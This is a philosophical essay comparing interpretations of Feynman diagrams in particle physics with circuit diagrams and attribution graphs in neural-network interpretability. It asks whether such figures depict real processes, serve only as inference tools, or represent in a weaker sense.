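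In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues could predict the result more precisely. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in some texts with no visible sum, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so the model has to add 36 and 59 to predict the year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18.

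## The view that the figures show real steps

The literal reading of Feynman diagrams is as old as the diagrams, and Feynman held a version of it. Researchers who draw circuit diagrams have made similar claims about neural networks, and they can test some of these claims in ways that physicists cannot.

### Feynman, Dyson and the textbooks

Feynman first showed his diagrams to other physicists at a small meeting in Pennsylvania in the spring of 1948. Passon recounts that the reception was cold. Feynman argued from intuition and had no derivation, and Niels Bohr objected that quantum mechanics does not allow particles to have trajectories. Feynman had not meant the lines as trajectories, and Bohr conceded at the same meeting that he had misunderstood. In Dyson's view, only Feynman could use the theory at that point, because Feynman made up the rules by intuition as he went along. Dyson then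 derived the rules from quantum field theory.

In his 1951 lectures, Dyson told his students that the graphs were only drawings, then immediately added that Feynman regarded them as "a picture of an actual process which is occurring physically in space-time". The historian David Kaiser calls this disagreement the Feynman-Dyson split.

Feynman's unpublished notes support Dyson's report. *Feynman's Struggle and Dyson's Surprise* (Wüthrich, 2013) traces the diagrams to Feynman's attempts in 1947 to understand the Dirac equation, the basic equation for the electron, "not just in a mathematical way". The equation implies that an electron always moves at the speed of light, but nobody has observed one doing so. Earlier physicists had suggested that the electron quivers back and forth, and that experiments detect only its slower average motion. Feynman drew this quivering on a grid with one dimension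 of space and one of time. At each step the electron went left or right, and each reversal contributed a fixed factor. Adding up the contributions of all the zigzag paths between two points gave him a solution of the equation.

Feynman could not fit two interacting electrons into this scheme ("this stinks", he wrote in his notes). So he dropped the zigzags and kept only their sum, a function that describes how an electron gets from one point to another but not what it does on the way. The line in a Feynman diagram stands for this function. Wüthrich concludes that Feynman used the diagrams both to calculate and to represent a physical model. The model was also new, since earlier drawings showed jumps between energy levels, as in an atom, whereas Feynman's showed particles that travel freely, disappear and give rise to others.

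This evidence counts against the idea that the physical reading of the diagrams began with students misunderstanding a bookkeeping device, though it doesn't show that Feynman was right about what happens in a collision.

Students learned both views from the same textbooks. Kaiser found that textbook writers typically promise Dyson's derivation but introduce the diagrams first, and Passon notes that a standard 2014 textbook still presents them three chapters before it derives the rules. The diagrams also look like bubble-chamber photographs, which young physicists already knew how to read. In a popular 1960s textbook, Richard Mattuck compromised by talking about the diagrams as if they were physical while remembering that they were only "quasi-physical". Other authors warn students not to take the diagrams too literally, but usually don't say how literally they can be taken.

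### Reasons to believe in the internal lines

Some physicists take the diagrams literally. According to *The quantum field theory interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2015), a virtual particle is created at one point, travels with a definite energy and momentum, and ends at another point, and the diagrams "describe real processes occurring in physical space". Passon quotes the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek defending a looser version, in which the diagrams are pictures of processes "in a sense", provided that one ignores the shapes of the lines and gets the connections right. This nearly literal reading gives up trajectories but keeps the vertices and whatever links them.

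The usual argument for either version appeals to success. *Real or Not Real that is the question* (2020) argues that virtual particles help explain so many phenomena that it is hard to believe they do not exist. Philosophers call this a no-miracles argument, because it holds that a theory could keep making correct predictions about the world only by a miracle if the things it mentions were unreal. But diagrams also give good answers for the average of exp(−g x⁴), where nothing travels along their lines, so success alone is not enough. The argument needs a success that depends on the internal lines standing for something, and not just on the series being a good approximation.

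The philosopher Robert Weingard gave a more specific reason to accept virtual particles, although he ended up rejecting them. The operators that add and remove particles on the outer lines also act on the internal states. The mathematics therefore treats the two alike in at least one respect, and someone who accepts the outer particles needs a reason not to accept the virtual ones too.

The Feynman rules conserve energy and momentum at every vertex. In the muon example, this conservation gave the photon line a combination of energy and momentum that no detectable photon could have. The literal reader therefore gets no support from the explanation, found in many textbooks, that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle lets a virtual particle borrow energy for a very short time. Passon rejects that explanation, and so do Cangiotti, Arioli and Valente (2025) in *Approximations that matter*, even though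 they believe in virtual particles and he does not.

### Reactions that one diagram dominates

Some defenders stop short of calling virtual particles real. In 1988, Rom Harré rejected the view that they are merely formal tools, but he did not claim that they carry the interaction. Mario Bacelar Valente later looked for a position between these two. He argued that nobody had proved virtual particles to be mere tools, and he pointed out that in practice physicists calculate only a few terms of an infinite series. In some reactions, a single diagram accounts for nearly all of the result. It then seems natural to say that this diagram shows what mainly happens and that the others supply small corrections.

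Passon replies that this misreads the percentages. If the leading term yields 90% of a cross-section, that does not mean that 90% of the collisions go the way its diagram shows and the other 10% go some other way. Suppose a reaction has a probability of 0.1, and its leading diagram alone would give 0.09. If the amplitudes are positive real numbers, the total amplitude is about 0.316 and the leading diagram contributes 0.3, which leaves 0.016 for all the others. The square of 0.016 is only 0.3% of the total probability. The missing 9.7% comes from the product of the two contributions, so it cannot be assigned to either. The leading diagram alone may also give more than the total probability. If it gave 0.11, counting collisions this way would imply that it describes 110% of them.

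Passon mentions a real case of this kind. When colliding protons produce a Higgs boson, bottom-quark diagrams by themselves contribute only about 1% of the cross-section. Their interference with the top-quark diagrams is much larger and lowers the total.

He also objects that a general reading of the diagrams cannot rest on a few favourable reactions, since many reactions have several diagrams even at lowest order. Both replies are convincing against the claim that the dominant diagram shows what happens *most of the time*, but weaker against the claim that it shows *approximately* what happens every time. But a defender who falls back on the second claim has to explain how a picture of one photon can be approximately right about a single collision, and cannot do so by citing a percentage of the cross-section.

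### Processes and carriers instead of particles

Meinhard Kuhlmann suggests that the objections to a literal reading rest on a hidden assumption that the world consists of substances, meaning lasting things that have properties. If an internal line must stand for such a thing, one can ask how many there are and of what kind, and quantum theory gives no definite answer. Kuhlmann proposes to treat processes as basic instead. An internal line might then stand for part of a process that no object carries out. According to Passon, Kuhlmann admits that he still has to work out the details of such an ontology. Until someone does, it is hard to say which features of a diagram would correspond to which features of the process.

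Cangiotti and colleagues offer the most developed recent defence. They argue that the outer lines cannot explain why anything scatters, because the calculation treats the incoming and outgoing particles as free, as if they were infinitely far from the collision in time, and free particles do not affect one another. Only the internal lines bring in the interaction. The full series also diverges, so physicists have to cut it off after a few terms to get any prediction. Cangiotti and colleagues call an approximation "essential" if one cannot explain the phenomenon without it, and they argue that the truncated series, including its internal lines, is essential. Their example is electron-positron scattering, for which the two lowest-order diagrams already matched measurements made at Stanford in the 1970s.

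Cangiotti and colleagues then apply a test from the philosopher John Earman, who holds that an effect is not a genuine physical effect if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. Here the idealization is the free particles, which the outer lines of the diagrams represent. A standard formula can remove those lines, and the internal lines remain. They conclude that virtual particles are not particles but are real as carriers of the interaction between quantum fields. Fields need not come in definite numbers, so it does not matter that the number of virtual particles is indefinite.

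The test is less decisive than it looks. The stripping leaves a single function for the whole interaction, which separates into individual lines only when one expands it in a series again. That series needs the internal lines, but Passon points out that other methods of solving the same theories, such as calculations on a lattice of points, don't use them. Cangiotti and colleagues also say that the number of diagrams to include depends on how closely one wants to match the data. That makes sense for an approximation but much less sense for a list of events, since a better detector does not add steps to a collision. Their argument supports the reality of the interaction, which few of their opponents would deny, but it gives little support to the sequence of events in any particular diagram.

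### Circuits as mechanisms

In the essay *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits. Many later circuit diagrams are based on these claims. On this view, researchers who draw a circuit are recording something that formed during training, before anyone looked for it.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook 2024) defends this kind of research by comparing it to biology. Biologists explain how an organism does something by finding the parts involved, working out what each part does, and showing how they work together. Kästner and Crook think trained networks should be explained in the same way. The parts need not be neurons, layers or anything else the designers specified. They say that networks can be divided into such parts to varying degrees, and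 that only research can show how far this is possible for a given network.

The main example for this view is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. For each neuron in the early layers, Olah's team generated an image that strongly activates it, then used these images to sort the neurons into families. Some neurons seemed to respond to curves. The team followed the weights back from these neurons towards the input and found that detectors for simple edge patterns feed into detectors for lines and rough curves, which feed into detectors for full curves. The circuit covers five layers and about 50,000 weights, but a few sentences are enough to describe what it does.

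The researchers also tried to disprove their hypothesis. The neurons might have been responding to particular curved objects rather than to curves in general, so the team tested them on artificial images and found that changing the colour or filling made no difference. Finally, one researcher built the circuit by hand, choosing the weights according to the description, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, meaning one the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

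The rebuilt circuit is good evidence that the description leaves out nothing essential to detecting curves. It is weaker evidence about how InceptionV1 detects them, because two different circuits can respond alike. But the researchers had more than the responses to go on, because they had read the sequence of steps off InceptionV1's weights before they copied it. Physicists can't look up the steps of a particle collision in this way, or build a collision by hand.

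The curve circuit is also a favourable case because its lines are the network's own weights, which stay the same for every image. The arrows in an attribution graph are specific to a single prompt and a replacement model, so the evidence for the curve circuit does not automatically apply to those arrows.

### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a more general argument for the literal reading in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their Explanatory View Hypothesis is that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. They argue that a network that performs well on new inputs must have learned some of the structure in its training data, and that the way it uses this structure explains its outputs. They call the ideal account of this the "ur-explanation".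 Researchers try to match it, so an explanation can be wrong even if it predicts every output.

They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- *Model-level*: the explanation is about the network itself, and not about a larger product built around it.
- *Ontic*: it refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails this condition.
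- *Causal-mechanistic*: it leads step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" mentions real things but gives no steps.
- *Falsifiable*: some possible observation would count against it.

The third condition is demanding. Attribution graphs contain unexplained error nodes and take the attention patterns as given, so by this definition they are at best partial mechanistic explanations.

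Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful if the activity it predicts at each layer is also close to the network's real activity. This improves on comparing outputs, but matching activity is not enough by itself. The local replacement model would pass this test on its prompt even if its features were useless, because of its error terms. So we also need to know how much of the match comes from the parts that the figure explains.

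Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the no-miracles argument twice to support the view that there is an ur-explanation to find. First, the success of networks on new inputs would be miraculous if their internal activity did not correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activity at layer after layer, and still does so when the researcher intervenes, it would be a strange coincidence if the network worked quite differently.

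The argument's second step is stronger than its counterpart in physics, because it appeals to many intermediate results and not only to the final one. The first step adds less, since nobody doubts that a network goes through real steps. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, a complete list of the operations a network performs on an input is an exact explanation of its output, and even a formal proof of it, but is far too long to be illuminating. The open question is whether some much shorter account is also true. Their conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique does not follow, because two short accounts might both predict the activity well. They also accept that the best explanation depends on what its user already understands and how much precision the user needs, which fits better with a family of acceptable diagrams than with a single correct one.

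### What a literal reader has to claim

Anyone who reads a circuit diagram literally accepts claims about its nodes, its arrows and what it leaves out, and experiments test each kind of claim differently.

This view requires that the network use each node in the figure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that make this testable. If a node is labeled "Texas", first, its activity should correlate with Texas being mentioned or implied in the text. Second, removing that information should make the network worse at tasks that depend on it. Third, adding the information to an unrelated prompt should make the network behave as though Texas were involved. A node that fails the third test may only be a by-product of the computation. The second test can miss a node that the intact network uses, because other parts of the network can compensate when it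 is removed, as backup heads did in GPT-2 small when Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Movers.

On this view, an arrow means more than a correlation. If an arrow runs from the Dallas feature to the Texas feature, then changing the Dallas feature while holding everything else fixed should change the Texas feature, in the direction and by roughly the amount the arrow indicates. An experiment on the original network can refute this. It is less clear what an experiment that makes a very large change would refute. For example, someone who reads the addition graph literally need not have expected the answer 92, which the model failed to give.

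Someone who takes a diagram to be complete must hold that nothing outside it matters for the behaviour, and researchers can test this by ablating everything else. When Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside their diagram, the model still performed the task fairly well. But that test could not show whether the MLPs matter, because the researchers had chosen to study only attention heads and left the MLPs running. A literal reader therefore needs to know whether researchers found a missing part irrelevant or did not study it.

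The same three claims are much harder to test for a Feynman diagram. Measurements can show that one diagram is not enough, because the cross-section calculated from it is wrong, and they can reveal new particles that require new kinds of line. But no one can remove the virtual photon from a collision and leave the rest in place, and deleting its line from the calculation tests only the formula.

Even for networks, the 2020 claim that features are the *basic* units is hard to refute by experiment. Interventions can show that a feature has an effect, but not that it is basic. The results of Arora and colleagues suggest that ordinary neurons pass these tests as well as learned features do. If so, a literal reader can say that both diagrams show real parts of the network, but needs a further reason to call either kind of part basic.

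## The view that the figures are only tools for inference

Most philosophers of physics reject the literal reading of Feynman diagrams. Weingarten, who disagrees with them, calls their position the received view. On this view, a diagram helps physicists write down a term in a calculation and does not represent anything that happens in a collision. Michael Redhead, Robert Weingard and James Brown defended versions of this view before Passon did.

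The view goes back to Dyson, although he did not always keep to it. In *Feynman's Diagrams, Pictorial Representations and Styles of Scientific Thinking*, the philosophers Dorato and Rossanese quote an early paper in which Dyson described a diagram as "a picture of the physical processes" that give rise to a term. They cannot tell whether he meant "picture" literally.

Defenders of the received view rely on four arguments, which are far from equally good.

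### No trajectories

Brown argues from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle that the lines in a Feynman diagram cannot show a particle's trajectory. He reasons that a particle has no trajectory because it cannot have an exact position and an exact momentum at the same time. Forgione (2024), in *Feynman diagrams*, quotes a 2018 version of the argument in which Brown concludes that "there are no such things as trajectories".

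Bohr raised this objection in 1948 and withdrew it at the same meeting, and it has not become much stronger since. Forgione thinks it unlikely that Feynman overlooked the uncertainty principle, because Feynman had already discussed it in his dissertation. Feynman's formulation of quantum mechanics adds up amplitudes for every possible path between two points, so it does not assign the particle a single path. The objection also depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Dorato and Rossanese (2017), in *The nature of representation in Feynman diagrams*, point out that particles always have a definite position and velocity in Bohmian mechanics, a minority interpretation.

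The main weakness of Brown's argument is that someone can read the diagrams literally without assuming trajectories, as Wilczek does in his looser reading. The argument therefore refutes only readers who take the shape of a line to be the shape of a path.

Dorato and Rossanese offer a better argument about location. They hold that a process must take place in some limited region of space and time. But when the rules are written in terms of positions, physicists add up contributions from vertices at every point in space and time, so the result does not describe an event in any particular place. This argument relies on how physicists use the diagrams, not on an interpretation of quantum mechanics. A reader who never claimed that the vertices have locations can still accept it. However, it shows that even a single diagram stands for a sum over infinitely many possibilities, and such sums are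 a more serious problem for the literal reader.

### One term of a sum that physicists square as a whole

Physicists obtain a probability by adding the amplitudes of all the diagrams and squaring the total. Passon compares this with the double-slit experiment, in which electrons pass through a plate with two slits and build up a striped pattern on a screen. Physicists predict the stripes by adding the amplitudes for the two slits and squaring the sum. If half of the electrons went through each slit, the pattern would be the sum of two single-slit patterns, without the stripes. Passon concludes that a single term in such a sum, which is what a Feynman diagram stands for, does not refer to anything that physically happened.

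Weingard and Tobias Fox used the same reasoning against virtual particles. The diagrams in the sum differ in the number and kind of their internal lines, so there is no definite answer as to which virtual particles took part.

The term for one slit fails to describe what the electron does even in Bohmian mechanics, where every electron goes through one slit. This is because the wave that guides the electron goes through both.

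This is the strongest of the four arguments, and it refutes anyone who points to one diagram and says it shows what happened. But interference between the terms gives no reason to doubt a feature that all the diagrams for a reaction share. In quantum electrodynamics, for example, the electron's line never continues as the muon's in any diagram.

### One diagram, different stories

Passon developed another argument, for readers whom the double slit does not persuade, using Compton scattering, in which a photon bounces off an electron. The process has two lowest-order diagrams. One appears to show the electron absorbing the incoming photon and then emitting the outgoing one. The other appears to show the electron emitting the outgoing photon before the incoming one has reached it. This second sequence is strange, but it still involves only an electron and two photons.

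In the drawing with the reversed order, we can slide the vertex where the incoming photon arrives to an earlier time than the other vertex. All the connections stay the same, so by the usual rule this is the same diagram, with the same formula. But a viewer would now say that the incoming photon turns into an electron and a positron, and that the positron then meets the original electron, both disappear, and the outgoing photon appears in their place. On this description, the electron that leaves is not the one that arrived. Physicists count only one of these drawings, and nothing in the calculation gives a reason to prefer one description over the other.

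Feynman gave a reply of sorts in a 1949 paper on positrons, which Forgione quotes. He described a bombardier who flies low over a road and suddenly sees three. When two of them join and disappear, the bombardier realises that they were all one road with a long switchback. The redrawn Compton diagram likewise has a moment with three charged particles (the old electron, the positron and the new electron), but a single continuous line runs through all three. Feynman proposed to follow the whole line instead of going through it moment by moment.

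If we accept this, the two stories are two descriptions of one line. But then the diagram no longer shows the order of events or which particles exist at a given moment. It shows only the pattern of connections, which is the same in both drawings because the same three lines meet at each vertex. Passon's argument therefore refutes the view that a diagram shows a sequence of events. Wilczek's looser reading is still possible, but it leaves out most of what makes the diagram look like a process.

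Dorato and Rossanese also argue from redrawing, but less convincingly. The muon diagram turned on its side becomes a diagram for an electron scattering off a muon, and they object that two different processes would then have the same picture. But an N turned on its side becomes a Z, and readers tell the two letters apart by their orientation. Physicists likewise use the direction of time to see which lines come in and which go out.

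### Calculations without virtual particles

The remaining argument is that virtual particles appear only in some methods of calculation. They do not appear in lattice calculations, in which physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points and compute the results numerically. Physicists often use this method for the force that holds protons together, which is too strong for the perturbation series to work well. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* mentions more recent techniques that can, in some cases, "do the work of thousands of Feynman diagrams".

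Weingard's own reason for taking virtual particles seriously was that the same operators act on the external and internal lines. This reason also turned out to depend on how the theory is derived, because one can derive it from Feynman's sums over possibilities, which do not contain these operators.

Conversely, similar diagrams occur in theories without any quantum particles. Passon points out that physicists can solve the equations of classical fields in the same step-by-step way. Take an ordinary wave φ that slightly disturbs itself, so that

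φ = φ₀ + g G φ²

Here φ₀ is the wave as it would be without the disturbance, g is a small number, and G works out the effect that a source in one place has elsewhere. Replacing φ on the right by the whole right-hand side, over and over, gives

φ = φ₀ + g G φ₀² + 2g² G(φ₀ G φ₀²) + …

One can draw each term with an outer line for every φ₀, a vertex for every g and a further line for every G. In the last term shown, one of the G lines runs between two vertices, as the photon line does in the muon diagram. But there is only one wave, and nobody thinks it consists of small waves that travel along the lines and merge at the vertices.

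The lattice calculations do not disprove virtual particles, because a method can leave out something that exists. One can calculate the speed of a roller coaster at the bottom from its height at the top, ignoring friction, without describing the track in between, but the train still followed some track. The usual reason for believing in virtual particles is that they explain why the predictions succeed. The lattice calculations weaken this reason, since physicists can make successful predictions without virtual particles. Richard Arthur calls virtual particles fictions that explain nothing, whereas Cangiotti and colleagues hold that some phenomena cannot be explained without them. The classical waves, like the average of exp(−g x⁴), show only that the form of a diagram is not evidence for particles on its lines.

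### Did anyone observe a Higgs boson decaying into two photons?

Particle physicists describe their own experiments in ways that seem to contradict the received view. In 2012 the ATLAS and CMS collaborations at the Large Hadron Collider announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. They reported their results by "decay channel", and one of the most important was the decay of a Higgs boson into two photons. If the experimenters observed this decay, they apparently observed what a Feynman diagram shows.

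Passon examined how experimenters found the Higgs boson. They selected collisions that produced two energetic photons. For each pair, they used the photons' energies and directions to calculate the mass a single particle would need to decay into them. Most pairs did not come from Higgs bosons, and their masses formed a smooth curve. A small bump rose above this curve near 125 GeV, about 133 times the mass of a proton.

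But the collisions that form the background also end in two photons, so the Higgs contribution interferes with the background. The interference slightly raises the curve below the peak and lowers it above. Passon cites an estimate that this moves the peak down by roughly 100 MeV (0.1 GeV). Even with a perfect detector, the peak would therefore not be exactly at the Higgs mass. To obtain the mass, physicists in principle have to calculate the full prediction, including the background, for several possible masses and see which one fits the data best.

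It also follows that no individual pair of photons belongs either to the Higgs boson or to the background. Passon concludes that nobody can observe the decay in isolation. He does not doubt the discovery. He thinks the experiments confirmed the Standard Model's predictions for the whole reaction, which include terms for a Higgs boson with a mass of about 125 GeV.

His argument from redrawing applies here too. In another channel, the Higgs boson supposedly forms from top quarks, then decays into two Z bosons, which decay into four lighter particles. One can bend the same diagram, without changing the formula, so that the Higgs boson appears together with the two Z bosons and later annihilates with a pair of top quarks. Physicists never describe the discovery that way.

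The shift in the two-photon peak is less than a tenth of a percent of the Higgs mass. When ATLAS and CMS combined their measurements in 2015, they ignored it and reported 125.09 GeV, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.21 and a systematic uncertainty of 0.11. Passon accepts that this approximation is justified, but replies that his argument requires only that interference can occur, not that it is large. He is right if the question is whether each collision was a Higgs decay. The size matters to someone who wants to know how many extra photon pairs the Higgs boson causes, and for that purpose talk of decays is a very good approximation. But it approximates a rate, whereas a literal reader wants to know what happened in a single collision.

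### Inference without depiction

Brown compares Feynman diagrams, which on this view do not show processes, with Venn diagrams, in which overlapping circles stand for overlapping groups. The circles make an abstract relation visible, though the groups themselves have no shape. In Brown's view, Feynman diagrams do the same for probability amplitudes.

Brown contrasts Feynman diagrams with the force diagrams that students draw in mechanics. A student can look at a block on a slope, or a photograph of one, and draw the arrows on top of it. Brown says the rules connect a Feynman diagram to the mathematics, but "there is no guidance from the physical system".

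Brown's comparison with Venn diagrams gives good reason to deny that Feynman diagrams resemble collisions, but little reason to deny that they are about collisions. A figure can be about the world without resembling it. A circle for whales inside a circle for mammals looks nothing like a whale, but it represents all whales as mammals and would be wrong if some were not.

Dorato and Rossanese give a fuller account of how a diagram can be useful without being a picture. They adopt a scheme from the philosopher R. I. G. Hughes, who divides the use of a scientific model into three steps:

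- *Denotation*: the user lets parts of the model stand for things in the world.
- *Deduction*: the user works out a result within the model.
- *Interpretation*: the user translates the result back into a claim about the world.

Their example comes from Feynman's popular book on quantum electrodynamics. Two arrows at right angles, with lengths 0.3 and 0.4, stand for the amplitudes of two ways an event can happen. Joining them end to end gives an arrow of length 0.5, and squaring this gives 0.25. The user reads 0.25 as the probability of the event, which experimenters can check. In the muon case, the user denotes the incoming electron and positron and predicts the number of muons at each angle. The diagram is part of the deduction, and the parts of a deduction do not have to correspond to anything physical, just as carrying a 2 in long division does not have to correspond to moving any objects.

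Dorato and Rossanese call such models "inferential, non-representational devices". "Inferential" fits better than "non-representational". Hughes presented his scheme in *Models and Representation* as an account of how models represent. Dorato and Rossanese also say that the deduction lets physicists reason about a system through a surrogate. That is enough for the diagrams to represent collisions, although Dorato and Rossanese argue successfully that the diagrams do not depict them.

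### Attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses

Physicists also use Feynman diagrams when they are not calculating anything. Weingarten cites a 2021 paper by the ATLAS experiment on the search for a new heavy boson, which uses three diagrams to introduce the reactions but never derives a term from them. She takes this as evidence that the diagrams are representations. A defender of the received view could answer that the diagrams are still tools that help readers keep track of the particles the experimenters are looking for.

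Attribution graphs are tools of this more informal kind. Nobody needs one to calculate a network's output, since running the network produces it. Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs mostly to generate hypotheses, such as that one feature activates another and so makes a certain word more likely. They insist on testing these hypotheses by intervening on the original network.

In one case, Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the words "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it answered "basketball" with 65% confidence. In the graph, one path led from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another led from the name to basketball in particular. If the paths really run in parallel, suppressing the features at the start of one should make "basketball" less likely while having little effect on the other path. They tested this prediction on both paths, and the results were as expected.

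In another case the graph was little help. The model was asked to choose the year World War II ended from 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C), and it correctly answered B. The graph traced this answer back to the letter B in the question, which does not explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year. As in the Aunt Sally example, the crucial step was in the attention patterns. The researchers had to investigate further to find three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features matter.

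A researcher can use a graph to generate hypotheses and also think that it represents the network. Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs "describe the steps a model used". Their hypothesis about Michael Jordan was a claim about what happens inside the model, and the experiment could have refuted it. In Dorato and Rossanese's account, by contrast, the internal photon line expresses no claim that an experiment could test separately. So it would be a mistake to count Ameisen and colleagues as supporters of a received view about networks, whether or not the four arguments about Feynman diagrams also apply to networks.

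Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, come closer to such a view, but only as one option among several. They found that incompatible explanations of the same small network can pass the same tests. From what they call a pragmatic stance, this may not matter, because an explanation would be good enough if it allowed people to predict and control the network, regardless of how close it is to the truth.

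Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute about a method that finds a direction in a network's activity and changes the network's behaviour by altering the activity along that direction. Critics argued that the intervention can work by switching on normally dormant pathways, and that the resulting explanation then misrepresents how the network works. The method's defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation can still be used to predict and manipulate the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute goes away once both sides state what they want from an explanation.

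Someone who takes the pragmatic stance asks only for prediction and control and leaves open whether the explanation is also true, so this stance does not deny representation either. Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria for those who want more. Sometimes, though, even control requires caring about truth. If an intervention works through a dormant pathway, a researcher learns little from it about what the network will do when left alone.

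### Why does the tool work?

The main objection to the received view is a modest form of the no-miracles argument. Feynman diagrams have helped physicists predict the strength of the electron's magnetism with a precision few other scientific predictions match, and it would be odd if the diagrams represented nothing about electrons and light correctly.

One of Dorato and Rossanese's two replies is that physicists do not need the diagrams, because they could evaluate the same integrals without drawing anything. This is true, but the successful predictions then come from the integrals, and we can still ask what the integrals get right. Forgione similarly argues against Passon that if the parts of a diagram correspond to parts of a formula, anyone who denies that the diagram has any relation to physical reality may have to deny it for the formula too. Passon can answer that the complete sum is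 about the world but no single term is. That is consistent with the double-slit argument, but giving this answer means accepting that a set of diagrams is about something physical.

The other reply is weak. It holds that the diagrams' success is no surprise because physicists devised them for exactly these calculations, but people also devise tools that fail. In the years after 1948, physicists tried the same diagrams on the forces inside atomic nuclei. Passon recounts that the diagrams helped them sort the simplest contributions, but that calculations of higher order were useless. The users' intentions were much the same in both fields, but the nuclear forces are too strong for the later terms to be small corrections. So a physical fact partly explains the diagrams' success, although it is a fact about the strength of a force and not about what happens along the lines.

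Some successes depend on a particular line. Forgione, following Robert Harlander, takes the case in which an electron and a positron turn into a quark and an antiquark. One lowest-order diagram has an internal photon and the other an internal Z boson, and together they give an amplitude of roughly

1/s + C/(s − M²)

where s is the square of the total energy, M is the mass of the Z boson and C is a constant. As the energy approaches M, about 91 GeV, the denominator of the second term almost vanishes and the term becomes very large. (A more exact formula keeps it finite.) The measured cross-section has a tall peak at that energy. The Z boson leaves no track in the detector, but without its line the calculation would not give the peak.

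This is good evidence that the line corresponds to a field that interacts with both electrons and quarks and whose particles have that mass. It does not show that a Z boson was present in any particular collision. Forgione himself compares asking whether one was with asking which slit the electron went through. The diagram is right about which interactions exist, and the double-slit argument gives no reason to doubt facts of that kind.

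The same objection applies to anyone who regards attribution graphs as mere sources of ideas. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influences another according to their graphs with what happened in the original network when they removed the first feature. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. This agreement would be hard to explain if the graphs got nothing right about how the features affect one another in the network. It is also far from perfect, so even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to find out which arrows are responsible for the agreement, because those are the ones to rely on when nobody has done the experiment.

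## The view that the figures are simplified models that represent without being literal

Several philosophers reject both the literal reading of Feynman diagrams and the received view. They agree with Passon that no single diagram shows what happened in a collision, but they think the diagrams still represent something. Some think it is an imagined world, and others think it is the range of things that a collision could involve. Researchers who study neural networks also have a theory of simplified models, called causal abstraction, which sets a much stricter standard.

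### Pictures of things that may not exist

Meynell (2018), in *Picturing Feynman Diagrams and the Epistemology of Understanding*, argues that critics of the diagrams confuse two meanings of "represent". To represent a thing can mean to stand for it, which requires the thing to exist, or to picture it, which does not. We can tell from the eyes and mouth in a picture of Santa Claus whether he is happy, and perhaps work out how the children next to him have behaved. If there are no virtual photons, a wavy line does not stand for one, but it may still picture one.

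Meynell's account relies on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who treats pictures as props in games of make-believe. In these games, "principles of generation" such as conventions, background knowledge and ordinary habits of seeing determine what a viewer should imagine. Meynell finds evidence that Feynman supplied such principles on purpose. His first published diagram is labelled with the words "electrons", "virtual quantum" and "time" as well as formulas, and he told the story of the bombardier to help readers imagine a positron. These words and the story would have had little purpose if the diagrams were only for calculating. Unlike the rules for calculating, the principles also leave some freedom, since one can imagine an electron line as a particle or as the direction in which a wave spreads.

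Meynell adds that in the 1950s physicists kept drawing similar diagrams for nuclear forces even when they could not use them to calculate anything. She infers that the pictures were useful in their own right. This practice is good evidence of how physicists used the diagrams but weak evidence that the pictures were accurate, and she concedes that experiments gave these particular diagrams little support.

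In her view, the pictures provide understanding, which need not be true in every detail. She quotes a letter that Feynman wrote about a year before presenting the diagrams. He wrote that to understand equations is "to be able to see some of the qualitative consequences" without solving them in detail. He thought a picture might turn out to be "entirely haywire while the equations are nearly right" and still help for a while. He also wanted several pictures of the same equations, hoping that a small change to one would remove a difficulty.

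None of this contradicts Passon, who denies that the diagrams represent or model *the underlying physical process*. Meynell claims only that they picture a process, which may be imaginary. Scientists usually expect more of a representation, because they want to use it to learn about the real thing. Weingarten objects that the make-believe account does not explain how we can draw conclusions about real particles from what we imagine. The objection is fair, and Meynell herself treats the imagined world's correspondence to the actual one as a separate question.

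### Weak representation

Forgione builds on Meynell's account and tries to connect Feynman diagrams to experiments. He says the diagrams "weakly" represent particle processes, by which he means that physicists use them to represent something, that their parts do not correspond one for one to parts of reality, and that they convey a story that gives the equations a physical meaning.

He compares them with Georges Seurat's painting of people relaxing on an island in the Seine. The people in it never existed, but we can learn from it what a Sunday afternoon there looked like in 1884. We should not use it to count the visitors on a particular day.

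The comparison with Seurat's painting shows that a picture can be informative without being literal. But the painting is informative about 1884 because Seurat could go and look at the island, and nobody can look inside a collision. Forgione points instead to measurements such as the Z boson peak, but these support only a claim about which fields interact. The diagram's account of the collision could be wrong even if that claim is right.

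Forgione also answers Passon's objections. Electron-positron scattering has two lowest-order diagrams. In one, the two particles annihilate and a new pair appears. In the other, both survive and exchange a photon. Forgione accepts that these are different stories, but holds that both represent the same event. He argues that a drawing made of lines and points is a classical description, so a quantum process unsurprisingly needs more than one. To the objection that diagrams can be redrawn, he replies that one can bend a diagram for Compton scattering into another diagram for Compton scattering, but never into one for the decay of a Higgs boson. A class of equivalent drawings therefore belongs to a particular process and represents what its stories have in common.

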